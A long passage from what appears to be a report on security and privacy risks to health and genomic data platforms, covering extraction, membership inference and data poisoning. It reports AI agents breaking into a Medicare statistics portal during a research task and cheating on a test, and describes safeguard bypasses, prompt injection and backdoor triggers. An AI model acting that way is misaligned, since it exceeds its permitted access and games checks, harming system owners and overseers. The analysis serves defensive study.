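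OpenAI had been more specific in its email to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way to regain access.

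That is plausible for an agent looking for spending figures. But an attacker who can run instructions and create files on a statistics server might also be able to change the statistics, and a researcher downloading them would have no obvious reason to suspect it.

The government also had to investigate an incident that was almost three months old. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it a week after that.

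According to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October and described new internal measures. The government also commissioned a review of its own readiness. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), covers obligations to report such incidents, criminal law and how agencies share information.

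### Deciding which attackers to plan for

No platform has the resources to defend itself against every attacker. Security teams therefore write a threat model, which sets out who is likely to attack, what they would want and which attacks the organisation will accept as a risk. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a US-funded telescope project in Chile, has been franker about this than most operators of scientific platforms. It assessed the risks to its Science Platform, where an estimated 7,500 researchers were to analyse the telescope's data, while still developing the platform's login system.

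The assessment advises against technical defences aimed at malicious employees or at highly capable attackers such as governments and sophisticated criminal gangs. One reason is that the platform's astronomical data, unpublished research and users' names and email addresses would not fetch much money or give a government much advantage. The observatory expected most attackers to want computing power, a ransom or the publicity of defacing a well-known website.

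The project also could not pay for the dedicated response team it would need to stop a government's hackers. Controls on employees are the most intrusive and slow down everybody's work, so the assessment leaves the risk from insiders to management, legal and personnel policies. According to the assessment, a particularly sophisticated attacker would probably succeed, which it calls "an acceptable risk for the project to take".

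This is sensible for a telescope but much less convincing for health data, because the first premise fails. The sellers on Xianyu evidently thought that UK Biobank records were worth money, even without names. Records with names attract thieves too. SBS reported that an attacker stole 6.5 terabytes of data from MediSecure, an Australian prescription delivery company, including patients' names, Medicare numbers, medicines and reasons for taking them. MediSecure was not a research platform, and its records were easier to exploit than de-identified ones, but a platform that holds detailed medical histories cannot assume that capable criminals will ignore it.

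Governments may also want data that no criminal could sell. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has warned that hostile states threaten AI research, and similar concerns lie behind US restrictions on which countries' researchers may use NIH's genomic data. The Rubin assessment is compatible with the Turing warning because it concerns images of the sky rather than a technology that governments are competing over. A genome collection used to train medical models is closer to the AI research that the Turing Institute describes. Its managers have much the same budget problem as the observatory, but any losses they accept would fall on participants, who cannot change their genomes.

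The events of 2026 make it riskier, even for astronomy, to rely on having nothing worth stealing. The assessment associates the ability to find or buy unknown flaws with well-funded attackers, who would have better targets than a telescope. But OpenAI's agents found several unknown flaws while trying to cheat on a test, and the Medicare agent broke into a statistics site during a research task. The resale value of the data played no part in either case. Both cases involved a leading company's internal models running without the usual safeguards, so they do not prove that any petty criminal can now do the same.

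Much of the observatory's practical advice has held up better. The observatory assumes that some users' accounts will be compromised at any given time, so the platform should limit what each account can reach, detect intruders and cut them off quickly. It ranks slow patching and missing alerts as the most serious gaps. Hugging Face's experience supports this advice, since the agents got in with ordinary users' credentials and then exploited a badly configured account. In its timeline, as quoted by noze, the company concludes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

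The assessment lists data corruption as a low risk, alongside data theft through a compromised user account. The ranking for corruption looks too low for a platform that feeds AI models, because restoring the files does not repair a model already trained on the corrupted data.

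## How models reveal the records they were trained on or given

A model trained on a platform's data can leak that data even if the platform's servers are secure. An attacker needs only the model's weights or a way to query it. The output may be a copy of a real record or a fabricated one, and the two can look alike.

### Why training stores some records

A language model's loss on a record is low when the model gives a high probability to each next fragment of text. Phrases such as "no acute distress" appear in thousands of hospital notes, which all push the model's weights in much the same direction. But no general pattern predicts the digits of a patient's phone number, so training can lower the loss on them only by fitting the weights to that one record.

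A single training step on a record usually leaves little trace, because later records change the same weights in other ways. Each extra copy of the record repeats the step, as does each extra pass through the dataset. Clinicians often copy text from one note into the next, so a hospital dataset can repeat the same patient's details many times. Models also seem less likely to memorise examples from early in training than later ones, according to evidence cited by Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*.

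Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition on four models of DNA. They trained each model on 1,000 sequences plus 100 canaries, which were random strings of 64 DNA letters. Each canary appeared 1, 5, 10 or 20 times. They then gave the model the start of a canary and searched for the most probable continuations. With the smallest model, they recovered 8–12% of the canaries that had appeared once and 88–100% of those that had appeared 20 times. With DNABERT-2, a model that learns by filling gaps in a sequence, they recovered about 12–15% of canaries, however often they had appeared.

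These percentages may overstate how well the smallest model had learned the canaries. Its perplexity on them, roughly the number of equally likely letters it is choosing between, averaged 3.8 to 3.9. Random guessing among the four DNA letters would give 4, and perfect recall would give 1. The researchers ranked the true canary against the candidates from their search, which may be a more lenient test than having the model write it out. The increase in the percentages with repetition is better evidence of memorization than their size.

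Larger models also memorise more, because they have more weights to store details of individual records. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. They gave the models the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of 10,000 emails. The model with 1 billion weights reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.76% of the emails, compared with 1.3% for the 2.8-billion-weight model and 3.07% for the 12-billion-weight model.

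Rare content is harder to predict, because a model may memorise it or never learn it. In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) planted artificial features in a few medical images and trained image generators on them. The generators either forgot the feature or memorised the whole image. They never learned to add the feature to new images, as they would with an ordinary anatomical variation. Unusual prompts tended to reproduce the memorised image, while ordinary prompts suppressed the feature even when it had appeared repeatedly in training. A generator could therefore leave out a patient's rare condition or reproduce that patient's scan.

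### How researchers measure extraction

A training record is extractable if someone without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model output the record or a close copy. Nobody can try every prompt, so researchers usually measure discoverable extraction, which is narrower. They take a record known to be in the training data, give the model the first part and check whether it produces the rest, as Hayes and colleagues did with the Enron emails. An attacker could use this method only if they already had the start of the record.

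The usual version of the test makes one attempt, always picking the most probable next token, and can miss memorised text. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the 12-billion-weight model got the first 36 tokens right, but the correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so the output departed from the passage there and never returned to it. Many chatbots instead pick each token partly at random, favouring the more probable ones. With such sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage.

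Hayes and colleagues therefore define extraction by how many queries it takes to reach a given chance of success. If one query returns the record with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the probability that a single query succeeds, is 0.001, then the probability of at least one success after 1,000 queries is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. After about 2,300 queries it reaches 90%. With enough queries, the share of Enron emails that Hayes and colleagues counted as extractable rose from 1.3% to 9.04% for the 2.8-billion-weight model, and from 3.07% to 16.07% for the largest.

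The formula counts a success even if the attacker cannot tell which output is the real record. In the example, 1,000 queries would return the real record about once, among roughly 999 other outputs. An attacker can check a phone number by calling it, but has no easy way to check a stranger's diagnosis.

With so many attempts, a model might produce the right text by luck. To test this, Hayes and colleagues ran the 2.8-billion-weight model on 10,000 emails from a different collection that was not in its training data. With 500,000 queries per email, only 0.3% of these emails reached a 90% chance of being reproduced, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The two collections differ in style, so the comparison is imperfect, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

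Only copying a training record counts as memorisation, so outputs that merely resemble a record need more careful interpretation. A model asked for a discharge summary can write a fluent one about a patient who does not exist. Given a real patient's list of medicines, it may correctly name the patient's disease, because certain drugs are usually prescribed for certain diseases. A correct inference can still expose something private, but deleting the patient's record from the training data would not prevent it, because the model could make the same inference about someone whose record was never in the data.

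Language models sometimes produce text that matches a record almost word for word even though the record was not in their training data, according to *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*. A close match therefore does not prove that a model was trained on the record, and researchers have to compare outputs with the training data itself. Outsiders usually cannot do this for commercial models.

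### From planted secrets to whole books

*Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this research to 2019, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues planted test sequences, called canaries, in training data and recovered them from the resulting models. Two years later, Carlini's group extracted hundreds of verbatim passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, without planting anything. They generated a large amount of text and picked out the passages the model gave suspiciously high probabilities. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got an early version of ChatGPT to output training data despite its safety training.

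Later experiments recovered much longer texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, a 2025 study led by A. Feder Cooper, found that Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books so thoroughly that it reproduced them almost in full when given a short opening passage.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. If the reply was roughly right, they kept asking for more. They then compared the output with the book, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed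 their safeguards, after which Claude produced 95.8% and GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%.

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. All four models have since been superseded. A famous novel is also close to the worst case, because the web contains many copies of it and many quotations from it. A discharge summary held under controlled access might appear in a training set once, if at all. The experiments are good evidence that commercial safeguards do not reliably stop extraction, but weak evidence about how much patient data these models hold.

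*Can Open Be Too Open?* points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce output filters on copies that people run themselves, so an attacker may face no safeguards. An attacker running a copy can also send as many queries as the hardware allows, which makes a small p more dangerous.

### Health records

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, the hospital dataset described earlier. The model reads a patient's history as a series of codes for diagnoses, medicines and test results, and predicts the codes that come next.

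The researchers varied how much an attacker already knew about a patient. They generated many possible continuations of the patient's history and counted a sensitive diagnosis as revealed if it appeared in more than 30% of them. When they supplied only the patient's age, no sensitive diagnosis passed this threshold. When they supplied the first 50 codes of the record, excluding any directly related to the condition, the model predicted a mental health diagnosis for 202 patients and was right for 72% of them. It missed almost nine in ten of the patients who had such a diagnosis. For infectious diseases, it flagged only 23 patients and was right for 41%.

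An attacker would need dozens of entries from someone's hospital record to learn one additional probable diagnosis. A stranger is unlikely to have those entries, but an insurer or a hospital employee might. A hidden psychiatric diagnosis could matter more to the patient than everything else in the record. The model's most accurate predictions about patients' histories were mostly of routine blood tests with normal results.

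It is also unclear how many of the correct predictions came from memory. For one patient, the model predicted HIV after a test showed a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. Tonekaboni and colleagues regard this as sensible medical reasoning. They were more suspicious when the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old who came to the emergency department with a history of falls. But heavy drinking is a common cause of falls, so the model could have based this prediction on a general pattern too.

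To test whether the model was recalling one person or had learned a general pattern, the researchers changed the patient's age and ran the model again. They reasoned that if a small change in age makes a prediction disappear, the model was probably recalling one person. In the two cases they show in detail, the predictions hardly changed for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern.

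This test can miss memorisation, because the model might recognise a patient from the sequence of codes, which stays the same. It can also wrongly suggest memorisation, because some diagnoses depend on age. A more direct check would be to train a second model without the patient's record and see whether it makes the same prediction, although repeating this for many patients takes a lot of computation.

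Free-text notes could reveal more than codes because they can contain names and unusual phrasing. In an earlier study that Tonekaboni and colleagues cite, simple probes failed to recover patients' identifiers from a language model trained on clinical notes. Stronger attacks might do better, and hospitals sometimes fine-tune models on notes that still contain names.

*Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* describes how a model could reveal a patient's information without any attacker. In its hypothetical case, a doctor types "Follow up with cardiology" into one patient's discharge note, and the autocomplete function adds another patient's name and a phone number from its training data. The output identifies the second patient directly, and the doctor needs no prior knowledge of that person. The paper also acknowledges that ordinary data breaches are often an easier way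 to get sensitive records than attacks on models. The sellers on Xianyu, for example, had whole tables of UK Biobank data and did not need to query a model thousands of times.

### Genomes

Genomic language models learn to continue DNA sequences much as chatbots continue text. Mao and colleagues attacked Evo 2, an open model trained on 8.8 trillion DNA letters from public sources. They used the version with 7 billion weights and focused on phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and plasmids, which are small pieces of DNA that bacteria carry separately from their chromosomes.

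The attack starts with 300 or 500 letters of a known DNA sequence. The researchers had the model continue each prompt up to 30 times, generating 5,000 letters each time, and looked for groups of at least eight nearly identical continuations. They expected the model to produce something different each time if it was inventing DNA, but to repeat a sequence it had memorised. An attacker can check for this repetition without seeing the training data or the model's probabilities.

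Mao and colleagues found 888 such groups out of a planned 2.7 million continuations. In 85 of them, at least one continuation matched 500 or more letters of a training sequence that was not the source of the prompt. The researchers then removed repetitive DNA and sequences that matched several records, which left 22.

Related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so even these matches could have come from a relative of the target sequence. If the attacker's own collection contained that relative, the attack would reveal little. When the researchers excluded targets with a 99% identical relative in that collection, 11 of the 22 matches remained. When they also excluded those with a 98% identical relative, four remained, and these came from only two stretches of DNA, one in a phage and one in a plasmid. The longest match was 3,640 letters, so the model can reproduce long training sequences,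 but the attack rarely succeeded. The researchers searched only part of the training data for matches, so the model may have seen those two stretches many times in the rest of the data.

None of this revealed anything about a person, because the sequences were public and came from phages and bacteria. A similar attack on human genomes would need a much stricter test for a match, because any two people's DNA agrees at about 99.9% of positions. Output that matches someone's genome at 99% could have come from almost anybody. The private information is in the differences, and a few hundred of them can be enough to identify a person.

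Nemecek and colleagues studied a situation closer to that of a hospital with few patients. They fine-tuned the original Evo, which also has 7 billion weights, on sets of 1,000 sequences from bacteria, yeast and a mixed collection. They recovered every canary, including those that appeared only once, even though their fine-tuning method updates only a small set of added weights. The attacker had to know the start of each canary, and the canaries were random letters, so again nobody's privacy was at stake. They caution that real sequences might behave differently and that larger datasets might reduce the effect. Still, fine-tuning on a few patients' genomes looks riskier than adding the same genomes to a training set of trillions of letters.

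### Medical images

Image generators have the highest rates of copying. Hospitals hope to use them to create artificial scans that they can share freely because the scans belong to no real patient. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, using diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image.

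In one study, models were trained separately on knee MRI scans, brain MRI scans, CT scans of heart arteries and chest X-rays. Each model then generated as many images as it had been trained on, without any prompt. On average, the models copied 37.2% of their training scans, and 68.7% of the images they generated were copies. Copies made up more than 80% of the output from the CT models, which were trained on only 242 scans, and still made up more than half of the output after training on 10,000 chest X-rays.

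Dar and colleagues used software to find copies by comparing generated images with training scans. They counted rotated, mirrored and slightly altered versions as copies, and some of the MRI copies had lost fine detail. The software detected 81–100% of the copies and wrongly flagged 5–15% of the new images when checked against a person's judgement on samples of 100 image pairs. The true rates may therefore differ somewhat, but errors of that size cannot explain most of the copying. The researchers also found that larger training sets and smaller models reduced memorisation, while training for too long increased it.

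This attack required no knowledge of any patient, and the output could be an entire scan that the attacker had never seen. The scan would have no name attached, so to learn about a particular person, the attacker would have to link it to them, for instance by matching it to another scan of the same patient. The attacker would also have to work out which images were copies. Dar and colleagues had the training scans for comparison, but an attacker without them could generate many images and look for ones that recur, as Mao and colleagues did with DNA.

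### Leaks from retrieval

A model can also reveal records it was not trained on, through retrieval. If the search does not check the user's permissions, the model may quote or summarise a document the user is not allowed to read.

A genome platform might offer an assistant that searches both its public guides and its controlled-access clinical notes. If the search runs with the platform's own permissions, a visitor who asks about patients with a rare syndrome could receive a summary of notes reserved for approved users. The visitor needs to know only the syndrome's name and may need only one query. The answer can include details that nobody outside the hospital knew.

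*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that a system can leak records it was given even if the model itself is safe, and that defences against memorisation do not prevent this. The survey also describes less obvious routes. Someone can hide instructions in a document that make an AI agent summarise private material when it reads them. Many systems store documents as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the way a search matches these can reveal what a hidden document is about. Some assistants keep notes from earlier conversations, which can carry one user's data into another user's answers if the system does not separate them properly.

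Hashemi Natanzi and Tang report no experiments of their own on such leaks, so their survey does not show how often the leaks happen. The basic mechanism needs little proof, since a search tool with access to every document will return restricted ones unless something stops it. It is less certain that the usual restrictions, such as those on M3, withstand a determined attacker.

To stop such a leak, a platform can check each user's permissions before the search. It must also find copies of the text already stored elsewhere, such as in saved conversations and the logs of an outside AI provider.

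## Testing whether a person's record was in the training data

The presence of a person's record in a dataset can reveal something private. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well a patient's cancer will respond to immunotherapy. Everyone in the training data had cancer, so anyone who can show that a particular person's blood test was included learns that person's diagnosis. This attack, called membership inference, can work even if the model doesn't reproduce any record.

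The attacker usually must already have the person's record, or a good part of it, which limits who can attempt the attack and what they gain from it. Someone who holds a pathology report describing a tumour learns little by finding that report in a cancer dataset. But a genome or a blood test alone may give no sign of the disease, so finding it in the dataset could reveal the diagnosis. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that membership can also reveal which hospital treated the patient.

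*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that the danger is often overstated. Most datasets cover only a sample of the population, so people can plausibly deny what an attacker infers about them. This is a fair point about general collections such as UK Biobank, where taking part reveals little about a person's health. But the review accepts that exposing someone's membership of a mental health study or an addiction treatment programme can itself violate their privacy.

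### Finding one person in pooled DNA

The earliest well-known attack of this kind did not involve a machine-learning model. Genetic studies of a disease compare patients with healthy people at hundreds of thousands of sites where human DNA commonly varies. Many published only how frequent each variant was in each group, partly to hide the individuals. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that these frequencies do not hide them from someone who has a person's DNA profile. For each site j, their method calculates

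D_j = |Y_j − Pop_j| − |Y_j − M_j|

Y_j is the frequency of a variant in the person's DNA. It is 0, 0.5 or 1 because people carry two copies. Pop_j is the variant's frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry, and M_j is its frequency in the study. D_j is positive if Y_j is closer to M_j than to Pop_j.

Suppose that 30% of copies in the population are variant A, and a woman with two copies of A joins a study of 500 people. On average, she raises the study's frequency from 30% to 30.14%. Chance differences between the study and the population are typically about ten times larger than that, so a single site tells the attacker almost nothing. But chance differences go in both directions and largely cancel over many sites, while her own contribution always pulls the study towards her DNA. The test therefore combines all s sites:

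T = mean(D) × √s / SD(D)

SD(D) is the standard deviation of D across the sites. A large positive T suggests that she took part.

Homer and colleagues tried this on laboratory mixtures of DNA from known people. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every contributor they tested for and wrongly flagged nobody, even when each person supplied only about 0.1% of the DNA. Testing 50,000 sites separated contributors from non-contributors as well as testing 500,000. In mixtures of two people, the contributors' parents and children also scored high. A relative's DNA may therefore be enough to expose a participant, and a relative who never took part could be mistaken for one.

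The paper led NIH to extend dbGaP's access controls to some of the pooled figures, according to Pereira, Gibbs and McGuire (2014), in *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research*. Wright, Koornhof and colleagues (2013), in *Ethical and legal implications of whole genome and whole exome sequencing*, report that the European Genome-phenome Archive also moved away from open access.

Critics called the restrictions an overreaction that would hold up science. Pereira and colleagues add that many participants don't want this protection. In a trial with 323 people in genomic research, 84% agreed to open release of their data, and 53% still chose it after researchers had explained the alternatives. Pereira and colleagues would let participants decide for themselves. But a participant's DNA also reveals information about relatives, and nobody has asked for their consent.

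Genomic "beacons" release even less than frequencies, answering only yes or no to questions such as "does anyone in this dataset have a T at this position?" These answers can still reveal whether a person is in the dataset if that person has rare variants. Suppose a beacon covers 1,000 people and the attacker's target has a variant that one person in 10,000 carries. If the target is not in the dataset, the chance that the beacon still answers yes is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%. The chance of getting a yes for all five of five such variants without the target is about 0.095^5, or 1 in 130,000. This assumes that people do not inherit the five variants together and that none of the target's relatives is in the dataset. Nemecek and colleagues cite a later attack by Ayoz and colleagues that recovered parts of the underlying genomes from beacons, rather than only membership.

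### From a model's loss to an accusation

Attacks on trained models use a similar comparison. A model tends to have a slightly lower loss on records it was trained on, but a very ordinary record has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data. The attacker therefore needs to compare the record's loss with what it would have been if the model had been trained without that record.

To estimate this, the attacker trains reference models on similar data, some with the record and some without it. The losses of each group form a bell curve, and the attacker checks which curve better fits the loss of the model under attack:

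Λ = p(loss, if the record was in the training data) / p(loss, if it was not)

Suppose the loss on a record averages 0.4 in reference models trained with it and 0.6 in those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the attacked model's loss on the record is 0.4, the likelihood ratio Λ is e², or about 7.4. The attacker declares the record a member if Λ exceeds a chosen threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more members.

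Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

These attacks used to take a lot of computation because they required training many reference models. Knolle and colleagues report that the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) usually needs more than 100 reference models, while a newer version needs only one or two. They tested the newer version on two public chest X-ray models from the TorchXRayVision library, using a third public model as the only reference, so they did not have to train any models. The AUC was 0.65 for the model trained on MIMIC-CXR and 0.61 for the other. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the scores may partly reflect differences between the hospitals' images. Knolle and colleagues reply that a real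 attacker would face the same differences.

### How often an accusation is right

AUC and average accuracy can both make an attack look more useful than it is. For example, if a dataset contains 10,000 people from a population of 1,000,000, a program that labels everyone a non-member is 99% accurate but identifies none of the members.

Now take an attack with a true-positive rate of 10%, meaning that it detects one member in ten, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly accuses one non-member in a thousand:

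- correct accusations: 10,000 × 10% = 1,000
- false accusations: 990,000 × 0.1% = 990

A positive result is therefore right only about half the time. If the false-positive rate were 1%, there would be 9,900 false positives, and a positive result would be right about 9% of the time. Because non-members far outnumber members, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false positives than true ones. This is why researchers report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, usually 1% or less.

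The reliability of a positive result also depends on what the attacker already knows. If other evidence suggests that a person has a 50% chance of being in the dataset, a positive result from the same attack is right 99% of the time. An insurer could not use the attack to search a whole country for cancer patients, but a positive result could be strong evidence against someone known to have attended the clinic that supplied the data.

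### The dispute over large language models

For several years, researchers disagreed about whether membership inference works on large language models. Some papers reported an AUC of around 0.8. But in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan and colleagues tested models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and found that attacks barely beat guessing when the training set was large.

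Much of the disagreement came from flawed tests. Several benchmarks used old documents as members and documents written after the model's training as non-members. WikiMIA, for example, compares Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023. An attack can score well on these benchmarks by recognising newer topics and vocabulary. Das and colleagues showed this by beating the best reported attacks with simple classifiers that did not use the model.

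In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer benchmark from the published training data of OLMo 2, a family of open models. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and on date and quality where they could, and removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. A classifier that saw only the text then scored 0.50, the same as guessing. The best of 18 attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed the AUC of some attacks by up to 0.42, more than enough to explain the earlier successes.

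The weak results might reflect weak attacks, since few researchers can afford to train reference models of this size. To address this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). Their likelihood-ratio attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data.

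The attack worked better when a model was trained on the same data more than once. Hayes and colleagues trained a small model with either one pass through a full dataset or two passes through half of it, keeping the amount of training the same. The attack's AUC was 0.620 with one pass and 0.744 with two. With another model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

They also found that membership inference and extraction can give very different results. Of the 1,000 records that their attack rated most likely to be members, 713 were members. Yet extracting even the easiest of those would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model may therefore reveal that a record was in its training data even if it will not reproduce the record.

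Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment so far, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. They then repeated a late stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has 1 billion weights. The model's developer had already published a version trained on the same data without the added documents, so the team could isolate their effect.

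For documents that appeared once in this stage and never before it, the attack reached an AUC of 0.767, but it detected only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents it flagged would be non-members. Attacks without a reference model detected at most 1.6% of members. Detection reached 79% for papers that had appeared eight times, but that figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

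Banaei and colleagues also found that comparing two models can mislead. Scientific papers they had left out of training still became easier for the model to predict, because it had trained on similar papers. This shift was almost twice as large as the extra gain from including a particular paper. Similarly, a model trained on one hospital's notes could find a patient's notes easier to predict without having trained on them, just because the same doctors wrote the notes it was trained on.

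These experiments largely settle the dispute. Training on a document leaves a trace, but one exposure among billions of words is rarely enough to show that the document was in the training data. The trace is much clearer for a collection of documents. With about 13 matched pairs of documents, Banaei and colleagues could usually detect that the model had trained on the included ones. This is mainly useful to data owners auditing a model, but it might also reveal that a hospital dataset used for training included a particular patient, if that patient had dozens of notes in it.

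### Medical and genomic models

Medical models often lack the protection that huge training sets give, because their developers may have only a few thousand records and train on them many times. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites small hospital cohorts as a reason to expect more memorisation and therefore more successful attacks.

Results from Nemecek and colleagues fit this expectation. Their likelihood-ratio attack on genomic models fine-tuned on 1,000 DNA sequences reached an AUC of 0.70 to 0.79 across four models and four datasets. As with their extraction tests, the result may not carry over to patients' genomes.

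Results for fine-tuned language models vary widely. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) tested attacks on models fine-tuned on two medical datasets. At a 1% false-positive rate, its best attack detected 53.8% of members in a set of medical instructions, but no more than 17.2% in a healthcare dataset. A classifier that used only the words detected at most 1.4%, so differences in wording between members and non-members are unlikely to explain the attack's success.

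Even at 53.8%, the attack could not reliably find members in a large population. In the earlier example of 10,000 members among a million people, it would correctly flag 5,380 members and wrongly flag 9,900 non-members. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek and Yun, 2025) tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about patients' health records, and found only "limited but measurable" leakage.

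All these figures are averages over many records, and Knolle and colleagues show that averages can hide the people most at risk. They used seven clinical datasets, including X-rays, mammograms, heart traces and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They could then compare, for every record, the models that had seen it with those that had not:

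AUC for one record = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rescaled confidence in the right answer, for models trained with and without the record. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The record in the earlier example, with its two bell curves centred on 0.4 and 0.6, would score 0.92 if losses were used instead of confidence.

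Averaged over all records, the attacks looked little better than guessing, but they worked almost perfectly on a few patients in every dataset. Larger models exposed more of these patients. For skin images, the attacks scored 0.95 or more on no patients with a small model, but on about one in ten with a much larger model that was also better at diagnosis.

Knolle and colleagues gave each patient the score of their most exposed record. This raises the scores of people with many records, but luck alone could hardly push a score from 0.5 to 0.95. A more important limitation is that the scores are based on an attacker who has many reference models and data from the same source. The attack on the public X-ray models, which used a single reference model, is closer to what an outsider could easily do.

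An attacker may not need the whole record to infer that a person was in the training data. In the emergency department data, some patients remained highly exposed when the attacker knew only basic facts such as their age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. Tonekaboni and colleagues had written that membership inference would be far more concerning if it worked with much less information about a person, as it did for these patients.

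The most exposed records often belonged to groups that were rare in the training data, probably because a model has fewer similar records to learn a general pattern from. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset, even though the models were trained only to judge breast density. In the emergency department data, patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, appeared among the most exposed records more than twice as often as expected. Black patients appeared 31% more often than expected, and cancer patients 18%.

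## Data poisoning in scientific repositories

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, whereas extraction and membership inference get information out of a model. The attacker does not need access to the model, only control over some of the data its developer will collect.

### What a poisoner has to control

A new deposit is often the easiest part of a repository for an attacker to control. GenBank and other public DNA archives accept sequences from laboratories around the world. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out that these archives design their submission procedures for speed and wide participation rather than to resist attackers.

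Changing an existing record is harder, because the attacker needs the access rights of its owner or of the platform's staff. The write-access credentials that OpenAI's agents found on Hugging Face would have allowed this. An attacker can also change a label without altering the data, for instance by marking a harmful genetic variant as harmless.

Some datasets are only an index of web addresses from which each user downloads the files. Whoever controls an address can change what later users download. *Can Open Be Too Open?* explains that some developers publish their training data in this form for legal reasons and to save storage.

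The attacker's aim affects how much data they need and how likely anyone is to notice. Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything has to outweigh many good records, and the developer will probably see test scores fall. A targeted falsehood makes the model wrong about one subject, such as the safety of a vaccine, without affecting its other answers. A backdoor is even harder to notice, because the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* describes a hypothetical laboratory model that sabotages experiments when it encounters a particular chemical identifier.

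Checking contributors' identities keeps out casual vandals who would deposit false data. If the platform catches someone, it can also find and remove everything else that person submitted. But an identity check does not verify the data, and it does not stop an attacker who works at a genuine laboratory or steals a contributor's login.

Honest contributors also submit a lot of bad data. Koilakos and colleagues cite a 2020 search by Steinegger and Salzberg that identified more than 2,000,000 contaminated entries in GenBank. These entries contain DNA from the wrong organism, usually by accident. If that many accidental errors can remain in a major archive, a few deliberate ones could too.

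### Addresses that change hands and edits timed for a snapshot

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked how an attacker could be sure of getting data into a training set. They found two weaknesses in datasets that developers collect from the web.

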